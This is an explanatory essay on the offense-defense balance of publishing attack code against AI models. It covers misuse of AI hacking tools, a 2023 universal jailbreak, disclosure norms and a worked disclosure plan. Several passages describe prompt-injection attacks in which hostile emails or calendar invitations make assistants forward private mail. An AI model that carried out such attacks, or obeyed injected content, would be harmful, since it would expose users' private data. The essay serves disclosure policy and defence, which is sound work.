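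US copyright law separately restricts bypassing the technical locks on protected works. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems, and the US Copyright Office recommended against it. The office found that the main obstacles came from companies' control over their own services, such as their power to close accounts, which an exemption from copyright law would not have changed.

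## Does published attack code help attackers more than defenders?

Code for attacking models in a laboratory probably helps defenders more than attackers. This is less clear for packaged tools that work on live systems, because people with little skill can run them and the weaknesses they exploit often have no complete fix. The best-known reports of misuse concern AI-driven hacking tools, which break into ordinary computers. Security companies have confirmed less of this misuse than the headlines suggest.

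### A framework for judging a release

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine whether publishing research will increase or reduce deliberate misuse. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as faster scientific progress, so a release that increases misuse may still be worthwhile.

They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or learning it from each other. If so, publication adds little risk. But they reject a common version of this argument, that another team will soon publish the same thing or that earlier papers already contain most of it. They want researchers to ask themselves what decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to set policy but awkward for a single author, who can't withdraw what others have published.

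To use published research, attackers must also notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which may be nothing or may take a large investment. Research on defences can help them too. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a detector for such articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them first.

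An invented example shows who gains from each kind of release. Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse a new attack on email assistants:

| What the researchers publish | Who can carry out the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 people who could invent it themselves | 20 |
| A paper | Those 20, and 80 who could write the code from the paper | 100 |
| A paper and a packaged tool | Those 100, and 500 who could only run the tool | 600 |

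The other 400 can't even use the tool. Shevlane and Dafoe say publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Code mainly helps the less skilled among them, because experts could rebuild it from the paper.

How much publication helps defenders likewise depends on what they already know and can use. A company gains little from a warning about a weakness it already knows about, or from a technical paper that none of its staff can understand. It also matters how many more people will start working on a fix once they know about the problem.

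Finally, for defenders to benefit, a fix has to exist and reach the people who need it. A small change can fix some weaknesses, but others are part of how the system works. A website's owner can repair it for every visitor at once, but a fix that millions of people must install, or that requires them to change their habits, spreads slowly. Each of these considerations matters more when the possible harm is larger, whether it favours publishing the code or withholding it.

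### Why the case for disclosing software bugs may not carry over

Security researchers usually publish the software bugs they find, after warning the company that can fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that this often helps defenders. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the bug completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers might well have found the bug themselves, so keeping it secret would have protected people less than it seems.

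AI researchers have borrowed this reasoning. In 2019, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, defended the immediate release of his team's text generator by comparing it to information security research, where people need access to dangerous tools to guard against them. OpenAI used the same comparison to argue for caution and described its gradual release of the language model GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

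Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison fails when there is no patch. In one case they mention, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The weakness was that people recognise each other by voice, a habit they can't change quickly. Even a good detector might require companies to monitor calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. In an older example unrelated to AI, a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

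They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software bugs does. They base this on the properties of each field and don't measure harm.

Their AI examples also involve using a model as a weapon against people. Code that attacks models targets software, so the comparison with bugs fits it better in one respect. The provider of a hosted assistant can update it for every customer in a day. But the provider may not have a good fix, since adaptive attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

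Fixes are also hard to deliver when people run their own copies of a model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back or make anyone install an improved version. They accept that open-sourcing traditional software has helped defenders more than attackers, but expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models become more capable. Their argument is about releasing models rather than attack code, but it suggests that a published prompt injection could keep working for years against assistants built on an old copy of a model.

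### Two invented releases

Suppose a student publishes a new gradient attack on image classifiers, and a company publishes a packaged tool for testing email assistants. The user enters an assistant's address, and the tool sends hostile messages until the assistant forwards private mail.

| Consideration | Gradient attack on classifiers | Packaged tool for attacking assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Anyone trained in machine learning could build something similar | A few experts would, but most criminals wouldn't |
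| Can attackers use it? | They need programming skill and the model or a good substitute | They need only a computer and a target |
| Can defenders use it? | Yes, to measure defences and to train stronger models | Yes, including small firms with no security staff |
| Does a fix exist? | Partly, through adversarial training | Partly, through limits on what the assistant may do |
| Does the fix spread? | Slowly, since each model needs retraining | Quickly for hosted assistants, slowly for private copies |
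| Likely harm | Usually small | Stolen mail or money |

The gradient attack helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders need it to test whether their models are robust and few criminals have much use for it. Researchers allow only tiny changes to keep the test fair, but a criminal who wants to get a banned photograph past a filter has no such limit and can crop it, cover part of it or try another photograph. The attack would be more dangerous against a malware filter that ships with a product, because criminals could study an exact copy on their own computer and a successful evasion would be worth money.

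Shevlane and Dafoe's rule about earlier papers makes the student's case a little harder, because the student can't rely on PGD having been public since 2017 and has to ask whether the field should publish gradient attacks at all. The answer is probably still yes, because nobody could test a defence properly without them.

Releasing the packaged tool could help either attackers or defenders more. It gives the attack both to the 500 people in the earlier example who could never have written it and to developers who could never have afforded a professional test. The release does more good than harm if most developers run the tool and then stop their assistants from sending mail without confirmation. If most never hear of it, criminals will have many easy targets. The company can't know in advance which will happen, and in some countries it may also have to consider the laws on supplying hacking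 tools.

### Recorded misuse

HexStrike AI, Villager and CyberStrikeAI are the usual examples of open tools that criminals have adopted. All three use AI to carry out hacking, so their misuse is weak evidence about libraries such as Foolbox, which generates inputs that fool AI models. Most public information about their misuse comes from companies that sell protection against it, which have the best data but also benefit when a threat looks serious.

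#### HexStrike AI

HexStrike AI connects general-purpose language models such as Claude and GPT to more than 150 security programs. The user gives a broad instruction, and the model chooses which programs to run. The project's website presents it as a tool for authorised testing.

On 26 August 2025, Citrix disclosed three serious weaknesses in NetScaler, which companies use to control access to their networks. According to Check Point's *Hexstrike-AI*, within 12 hours criminals were discussing how to exploit them with HexStrike AI. One post in Russian claimed success, and other people offered to sell lists of apparently vulnerable systems.

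Check Point, a security company, confirmed that the posts existed. It did not name a victim or trace a break-in to HexStrike AI. Attackers were already exploiting one of the three weaknesses, but the company did not link those attacks to the tool either.

The report is also inconsistent about how much the tool helps. In its summary, attackers *claim* to have cut the time needed for an attack from days to under 10 minutes. Later, it states as fact that someone can *start* the work in under 10 minutes, which is much less impressive. The Hacker News kept the word "claim", but Check Point's conclusion presents the tool as already in use against live weaknesses.

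#### Villager

Villager combines DeepSeek's language models with the programs in Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers. In *Cyberspike Villager*, Regalado and Rousseau (2025) reported 10,030 downloads of the tool in its first two months on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the standard website for Python software. They work for Straiker, which sells security for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads* gave a slightly higher figure.

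A download count doesn't show how many people use a package, or how many of them are criminals. A computer that reinstalls the package every night adds 30 downloads a month, and security researchers who want to study the tool add more. Straiker's own figures are also hard to reconcile. Villager appeared on 23 July and the report on 11 September, so 10,030 downloads works out at about 200 a day. Yet Regalado and Rousseau observed a little over 200 every three days during their investigation, or about 70 a day. If both figures are right, the download rate had already fallen sharply.

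The claim that Villager was in "active use" is based on its presence on VirusTotal, a website where people upload files to check them for malware. An upload shows that somebody had the file, but not that they attacked anyone with it.

The maker's history is a better reason for suspicion. Villager comes from a Chinese group called Cyberspike, whose earlier product contained AsyncRAT, a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers. The earlier product could record keystrokes and take over webcams. Villager runs its hacking programs in temporary environments that erase their logs after 24 hours, although an honest tester would normally want to keep those logs for the client.

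Even so, Regalado and Rousseau name no victim. Other accounts made the evidence sound stronger. The headline of ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* attributed the downloads to "hackers". The AI-generated text of the OECD's *Chinese AI Tool 'Villager' Automates and Scales Cyberattacks* classifies the tool as an incident that has already caused harm, but it names no victim either.

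#### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI, a different project from the commercially licensed CyberStrike, is the only one of the three linked to a confirmed series of break-ins. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker used at least two commercial language models to plan the work and write programs, and then stole the complete database of login details from several organisations.

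Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, connected CyberStrikeAI to the attacks in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. It looked up an address that Amazon had linked to the attacks and found CyberStrikeAI running there. It also saw traffic from that address to a FortiGate device. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, doesn't mention CyberStrikeAI.

The attacker therefore probably had CyberStrikeAI, but how much it contributed to the attacks is unknown. Team Cymru last saw the tool at that address on 30 January, and AWS saw the attacker using the address until 18 February. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes an exposed server, apparently from the same campaign, with more than 1,400 files. These included the attacker's own programs for planning attacks with language models and for connecting to many compromised networks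 at once, so the attacker may have had little need for CyberStrikeAI.

Team Cymru found the tool at 21 addresses in just over five weeks. It tied one to the FortiGate attacks, and the rest could belong to criminals, professional testers or curious people. Klaas Meinke of the security company Hadrian went further and wrote in SC Media's *AI didn’t reinvent hacking, but tools like CyberStrikeAI sure changed it* that researchers had detected the tool's use in a successful attack.

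The FortiGate break-ins also involved a weakness with an easy, well-known fix that, in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, hadn't spread. The attacker guessed weak passwords on login pages that companies had left open to the internet without a second login step. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in FortiGate itself. When networks had better protection, the attacker usually failed and moved on.

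#### Crimes involving attacks on models

None of these reports describes a crime committed with an academic attack library such as CleverHans, Foolbox or ART. This is only weak evidence that such crimes don't happen, because the companies were investigating network break-ins and had no reason to look for someone who had altered an image to fool a filter. Such an attacker would leave behind only the image, which might not reveal what software produced it.

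In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gained access to the files of a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent had accidentally put them online. The agent ran on Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that comes with a component for jailbreaking language models. The attacker had this component installed, but Unit 42 doesn't report that anyone used it.

Academic work may also be reaching criminals. According to AWS, the FortiGate attacker's plans cited research on AI agents that hack computers. AWS took this to mean that the attacker follows the literature. But a language model wrote those plans, so it may have added the citations without the attacker having read the papers.

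### What defenders gain

The benefits to defenders are easier to document, because researchers publish them. Croce and Hein, for example, showed that other teams' robustness figures were too high. Pintor and colleagues could find the last-image flaw because the libraries' code is public.

These results show that open code corrects false claims, but not how many real attacks it prevents. That number would be very hard to measure because a company that repairs its assistant in time has nothing to report. The comparison with misuse is therefore between well-documented benefits to research and a few crimes in which the tool's contribution is uncertain.

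Open tools also help teams with little money. Erez and colleagues paid just under $15 for a scan with garak, which even a two-person company can afford. Without free tools, such a company would have to hire a specialist or release its assistant untested. Keeping attack code private would hurt the smallest defenders most, because large firms could still write their own attacks.

Defenders who can run a tool themselves also don't depend on a provider to allow their requests. When Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, investigated an attack on its systems in 2026, hosted language models refused to help, so it used an open-weight model that it could run without a provider's safeguards. Anyone studying an attack has to handle the same material as the attacker, and a provider's filter may be unable to distinguish between them.

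The same filters also hindered a real attacker. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed belonged to the Chinese-speaking attacker. The attacker did most of the AI-driven work with DeepSeek, which Unit 42 describes as having minimal safety controls. Both this case and Hugging Face's concern access to models, but the trade-off is similar for attack code. A restriction that depends on recognising bad intent will block some defenders, and determined attackers will look for a substitute.

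### What does withholding code still achieve?

Researchers who worry about misuse can publish a paper without its code. In the earlier example, this would cut the number of people able to carry out the attack from 600 to the 100 who don't need the code.

Skilled people have long been able to get around limits on release. After OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that a malicious group could do the same. But most people who might misuse an attack lack that training, so withholding the code could still stop many of them.

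AI agents weaken this protection because they can supply the missing skill. The agents in *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt some attacks from the papers' text alone, and on average these copies were only slightly weaker than the originals. Suppose agents could do the same for 300 of the 500 people who need a ready-made tool:

| | People the paper alone enables | Extra people the tool enables |
|---|---|---|
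| Without agents | 100 | 500 |
| With agents | 400 | 200 |

Withholding the code now stops 200 people instead of 500. The total with both paper and tool is still 600, but the paper alone is now enough for 400 of them, up from 100. Authors who used to worry mainly about their code would have to consider more carefully what they write in the paper.

The real attackers described above had not yet reached this point. AWS found that the FortiGate attacker couldn't compile custom attack programs or work out why an attack had failed, even with help from commercial language models. In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent downloaded published code from GitHub rather than writing an attack from a description. When that code failed, it searched for other popular attack code and chose a project partly because 258 people had starred it. That attack also failed, because the systems it found required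 a login. The attacker had more success by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. This agent, at least, started from published code, so withholding that code would have mattered.

Agents will probably get better at rebuilding attacks, so a cautious author shouldn't assume today's limits will last. An attacker also faces obstacles that *Jailbreak Foundry* didn't. A hosted model may refuse to rebuild the attack, and someone with little skill may not notice that the result is much weaker than the original.

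Withholding code also makes it harder for defenders to check published results, and agents can't easily fix this by rebuilding the attack. A rough copy may be good enough for a criminal, who just needs an attack that works, but a researcher checking a result needs the *same* attack. If a rebuilt attack fails against a defence, the tester can't tell whether the defence is strong or the copy is poor.

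Withholding attack code is most useful for a packaged tool aimed at live systems, especially if it only has to delay attackers until a fix is ready. It is least useful for a research attack whose paper explains every step, because withholding the code hardly hinders capable attackers but leaves testers without the exact version. An author who wants to keep such an attack from people with good AI agents would also have to leave key details out of the paper, which would make it hard for even expert readers to check.

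## When and in what form should attack code be released?

Researchers should usually tell the affected developers first, then publish on a date they have already announced. Material that works immediately against live systems should stay private until developers have some defence in place. Waiting for a complete fix makes less sense, because many attacks on models may never have one.

### Five forms of release

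Suppose a team can make email assistants forward private mail. It has written a paper and a program that generates hostile emails, and has collected some emails that already work. These are its main options, from most to least open:

| Form of release | What a reviewer can verify | What an attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | Every result, with the exact code | Only a target |
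| Everything, after notice to developers | The same, once the delay ends | The attack, until the delay ends |
| The code, without the most harmful material | That the method works on harmless examples | The working emails, though the program can generate new ones |
| Code on request | Everything, if the team approves the reviewer | The code, unless someone lies to get it or leaks it |
| A paper only | The reasoning, and whatever the reviewer can rebuild | The code, and any details missing from the paper |

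A team can combine these options, for example by publishing the paper now and the code later. It can also publish nothing. USENIX says in the ethics guidelines for its 2026 security conference that this is sometimes the most ethical choice.

If a team withholds a chatbot's responses because they contain dangerous instructions, outsiders can't check whether the judge scored them correctly.

### The 2023 universal jailbreak

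*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published by Zou, Wang and colleagues in July 2023, presented an automated way to find jailbreaks. The researchers developed it on open models, and some of the jailbreaks also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They told the companies hosting those models about the attack before publishing the paper and the code.

They gave several reasons for disclosing everything:

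- The techniques were easy to implement, and similar ones had already appeared in the literature.
- Any dedicated team would eventually have discovered them.
- People had already shared many handwritten jailbreaks, so the release would add relatively little direct harm "for the time being".
- The work could make the dangers clearer and encourage more research.

The first two reasons resemble the argument that Shevlane and Dafoe reject, since every team can point to the team before it. The third is stronger, but Zou and colleagues presented it as temporary because they expected the risks to grow as models began to act on their own. An assistant that can forward mail is such a system, so the reasoning from 2023 doesn't automatically justify a similar release today.

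The team was more careful with the examples on its website. It showed stored responses, choosing ones vague or indirect enough to do little harm. This kept the worst material away from casual visitors, but anyone able to run the code could produce more.

Advance notice also helped less than it would have for a software bug. The team expected some of the published jailbreaks to stop working after a while, but did not know how to fix the underlying weakness or whether anyone could.

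In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues look back on their work and describe a "gold rush" of research on both jailbreaks and defences. This is their own assessment, and more research on both sides doesn't show whether attack or defence benefited more. Ecosyste.ms' *LLM Attacks* lists the code under the MIT licence and records that the team released a faster, easier-to-use version in August 2024. A version like that mostly helps people who would have struggled with the original, so its release deserved a separate decision.

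### Why coordinated disclosure fits models poorly

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Google's Project Zero team popularised a 90-day limit for ordinary software. The deadline presses the developer to fix the flaw, and the delay gives users a chance to install the patch before the details become public.

A bug in an email program can usually be reported to one group of maintainers, but a jailbreak may work on models from a dozen companies. Researchers then have to test each model to find out which companies to tell, and each additional company they tell could leak the attack.

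Retraining also fixes a weakness less completely than a patch fixes a bug. The model becomes more likely to refuse attacks like those in its training data, but variations may still succeed, as Nasr and colleagues showed. After 90 days, developers might therefore have blocked only the examples a team sent them, and a team that waits for a complete fix might never publish.

A delay in releasing attack code works better if the researchers tie it to a specific defence outside the model. For example, the developer of an email assistant can require the user to confirm before the assistant sends any message. This is an ordinary software change, so the developer can say when it will be ready and the researchers can test it.

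### One report for many companies

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the systems let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The reporting forms ranged from seven to 53 fields.

The forms also missed information developers need. The same model may behave differently on a company's website, through its programming interface and inside another firm's product. Developers told the team they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

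Longpre and colleagues propose an open-source form, also called FLARE-AI. The reporter fills it in once, and the software creates a standard report and can send it to several developers, coordinators and public databases. Six fields are required, and others appear depending on the answers. Reporters who want to control who sees the flaw can download the report and send it themselves.

The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. FLARE-AI was still an early demonstration at publication, so nobody could yet say whether it led to faster fixes. Sending a report to ten organisations saves the reporter a lot of work, but any of them could leak it. If an attack has no fix yet, the first report could describe the harm and leave the working examples for a private follow-up.

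### How AI has shortened the useful delay

A delay protects users only while few other people know about the flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes three cases from 2026 that security analyst Himanshu Anand uses to argue that the 90-day limit no longer works.

In the first, Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let people get goods from an online shop for free. At that rate, about 24 people would have reported it by day 90, and others might have found it without reporting it.

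In the second, he used a language model to turn a published patch for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit. This took 30 minutes, while experienced people used to need days. The exploit could only disrupt a service, and he tried it on a test application on his own machine, so the result doesn't show that every patch is as easy to turn into an attack.

In the third case, a researcher had agreed on a five-day delay with Linux distributors, but within hours somebody else published details of the same kind of flaw. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

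Sometimes attackers don't need the patch. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, saw probes on his website about ten minutes after a patch went up for discussion, according to Willison (2026). He was used to this taking a few days. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his own AI agents could find the exploit when he knew only "roughly what it was about". One model refused the task, so he switched to another.

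These cases are striking and both men are experts, so they don't establish the usual delay. Maintainers also have more reports to deal with. Willison quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention.

Anand wants developers to fix critical flaws immediately and researchers to push for shorter delays. Madhavapeddy also wants faster patches and releases, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

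### Exploitarium

In June 2026, a researcher using the name "bikini" began using GitHub to publish exploits for open-source programs without notifying the maintainers. The collection, Exploitarium, grew from about 15 exploits to more than 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It covered ordinary software such as the Linux kernel, 7-Zip and the VLC media player. Bikini had used an OpenAI model to help find the flaws.

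bikini argued that people learn more from an exploit that works on current software than from one that requires them to install an old version. bikini also said that publication speeds up patching, which limits attackers who may already know about a flaw.

Some evidence supports the second argument. Another researcher independently reported the most serious flaw, in libssh2, a library for connecting securely to other computers. Twelve other issues received CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for security flaws. Ethan Andrews, a security analyst, wrote 44 rules to help companies detect attacks.

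But Andrews also said that attackers were exploiting the libssh2 flaw. The maintainers had fixed it in their development version but had not yet released an official update for ordinary users to install. It isn't clear whether the attackers used bikini's code. bikini had added a warning against malicious use, but admitted that the warning would not deter everyone.

Even a week's private notice would have let the maintainers start work before the code became public. The main drawback would have been that some learners had to install an older version, which seems minor compared with protecting users.

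### Which lessons apply to models?

Researchers who attack models should also assume that others may find the same weakness, so they should report it early. They should be careful with announcements, because naming the vulnerable assistants and outlining the weakness could help an attacker as much as the rumour about OCaml did.

The 30-minute exploit is less relevant to a hosted model. Attackers can study a software patch because the old and new code are both public, but a provider can retrain its model or change its filter without publishing the difference. Attackers can still study changes to an open-source assistant. If its developer adds a rule about calendar invitations, attackers who read the code will know to look for a weakness there.

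Advice to fix everything immediately can also be risky. A provider can add a confirmation step quickly, but hurried retraining may cause new problems, such as the false alarms from the detector that Zhang and colleagues retrained.

### Early warning for paying customers

Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, runs a bounty programme that pays researchers for new attacks on AI systems. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the team has released a scanner built on garak under the Apache 2.0 licence. The scanner comes with 179 community probes and six from the bounty programme. Customers of a paid edition can also use nearly 500 probes that 0DIN has not yet made public.

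These customers can test their systems before most attackers hear about a technique. Private probes also make it harder for developers to build a defence that passes only the public tests. Some openness is still better than none, because the 185 free probes give small companies a useful start.

A company that can't pay for access to private attack techniques stays exposed to anyone who discovers one independently. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open tools narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving both access to similar capabilities. Mozilla similarly argues that keeping its tools private would leave the wider internet weaker. Outsiders also can't check a score that depends on private probes.

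Mozilla promises to release more probes as 0DIN discloses the weaknesses, but it sets no deadline. It also has a financial reason to wait, because customers are paying for probes that others don't have. A fixed limit on how long each probe stays private would still give customers early warning, while assuring everyone else that they would eventually get the probe. 0DIN could also give free early access to volunteers who maintain open-source assistants.

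### What conferences ask of authors

Publishing security research can itself cause harm by giving malicious people new tools and methods, as *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) points out. Two leading conferences expect authors to consider this, but they have different rules:

| | USENIX Security 2026 | USENIX Security 2027 | IEEE S&P 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | Compulsory appendix | Strongly encouraged | Compulsory field when registering a paper |
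| When to tell developers | As soon as the authors find the flaw, unless they have strong reasons to wait | Refers authors to the 2026 ethics guidelines | By the rebuttal deadline, except in rare cases |
| Who checks | Reviewers | Reviewers | Reviewers, who can refer a paper to an ethics committee |

The 2026 guidelines from USENIX are the most detailed. Authors must consider everyone whom the research or its publication could affect, explain how they reduced the harm and justify the decision to publish. Pointing to a similar earlier paper or to approval from their university's ethics board isn't enough. They should also say whom they told about a flaw and what happened next. For a widespread flaw, the guidelines suggest using a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

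The exception that lets authors withhold dangerous attacks is meant to prevent misuse "before defenses are deployed". That wording suggests withholding them only temporarily, but some attacks on models may never have an adequate defence.

For 2027, USENIX dropped the compulsory appendix because it expects most papers to need little ethical analysis. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. Authors can show reviewers code in confidence and never publish it, so a dangerous attack can get some independent checking. Other researchers then have to trust a few reviewers who may have had little time to run the code.

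The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks researchers who submit new attacks to discuss whether and how people could use them for harm. Its deadline for telling developers about an attack is fairly late, so reviewers may read about it before the affected companies do, but the symposium strongly recommends earlier disclosure.

### A worked decision

Suppose two researchers discover that a certain kind of calendar invitation makes email assistants forward private mail. In tests on their own accounts, it works on assistants from four companies. It also works on an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers.

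The researchers have a paper, a program that generates new invitations, 40 invitations that already work and a simulated mailbox for measuring the attack. They consider five questions:

| Question | Based on | Answer | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers limit the harm? | USENIX | Yes, by asking users to confirm before mail leaves | A delay while they add this step |
| Could someone else find the attack? | The Decoder | Probably, and perhaps within weeks | A short delay |
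| Does the release add much to what attackers have? | Zou and colleagues | The general method adds little, but the 40 invitations could steal mail at once | Withholding the invitations |
| Does it affect several developers? | Longpre and colleagues | Yes, five | One standard report to all of them |
| What do other researchers need to check the result? | USENIX | The program and the simulated mailbox | Publishing both |

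The researchers report the attack to all five developers on the day they confirm it, and to a coordinator because it is widespread. They include the versions they tested, suggest the confirmation step, and say nothing in public.

They also tell the developers that they will publish in 45 days. This is half the usual limit for software, because the developers can add a confirmation step without retraining anything. The exact number is a judgement, but it gives everyone a date to work towards. Meanwhile, the researchers submit the paper and let the reviewers examine all the material in confidence.

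By day 45, three companies and the open-source project have added the confirmation step, and the researchers have checked that it stops the attack. The fourth company asks for more time. The researchers publish the paper and the simulated mailbox, with test invitations that only work inside it. They hold back the program for another 30 days, during which people who build or test defences can ask for a copy.

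After those 30 days, they release the program even if the fourth company hasn't acted. Its users remain at risk, but others may have found the attack by then, and a public warning lets users switch off the feature. They keep the 40 working invitations private because other researchers don't need them to check the result. Withholding them won't stop a skilled attacker, who can use the program to make more.

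The decision would be different if the developers could not add a confirmation step and could only block the 40 known invitations. The program could then produce new invitations that got through, and an extra 30 days would not help. The researchers would still publish the paper and the simulated mailbox, but would give the program only to people testing defences until developers found a better way to limit the harm.
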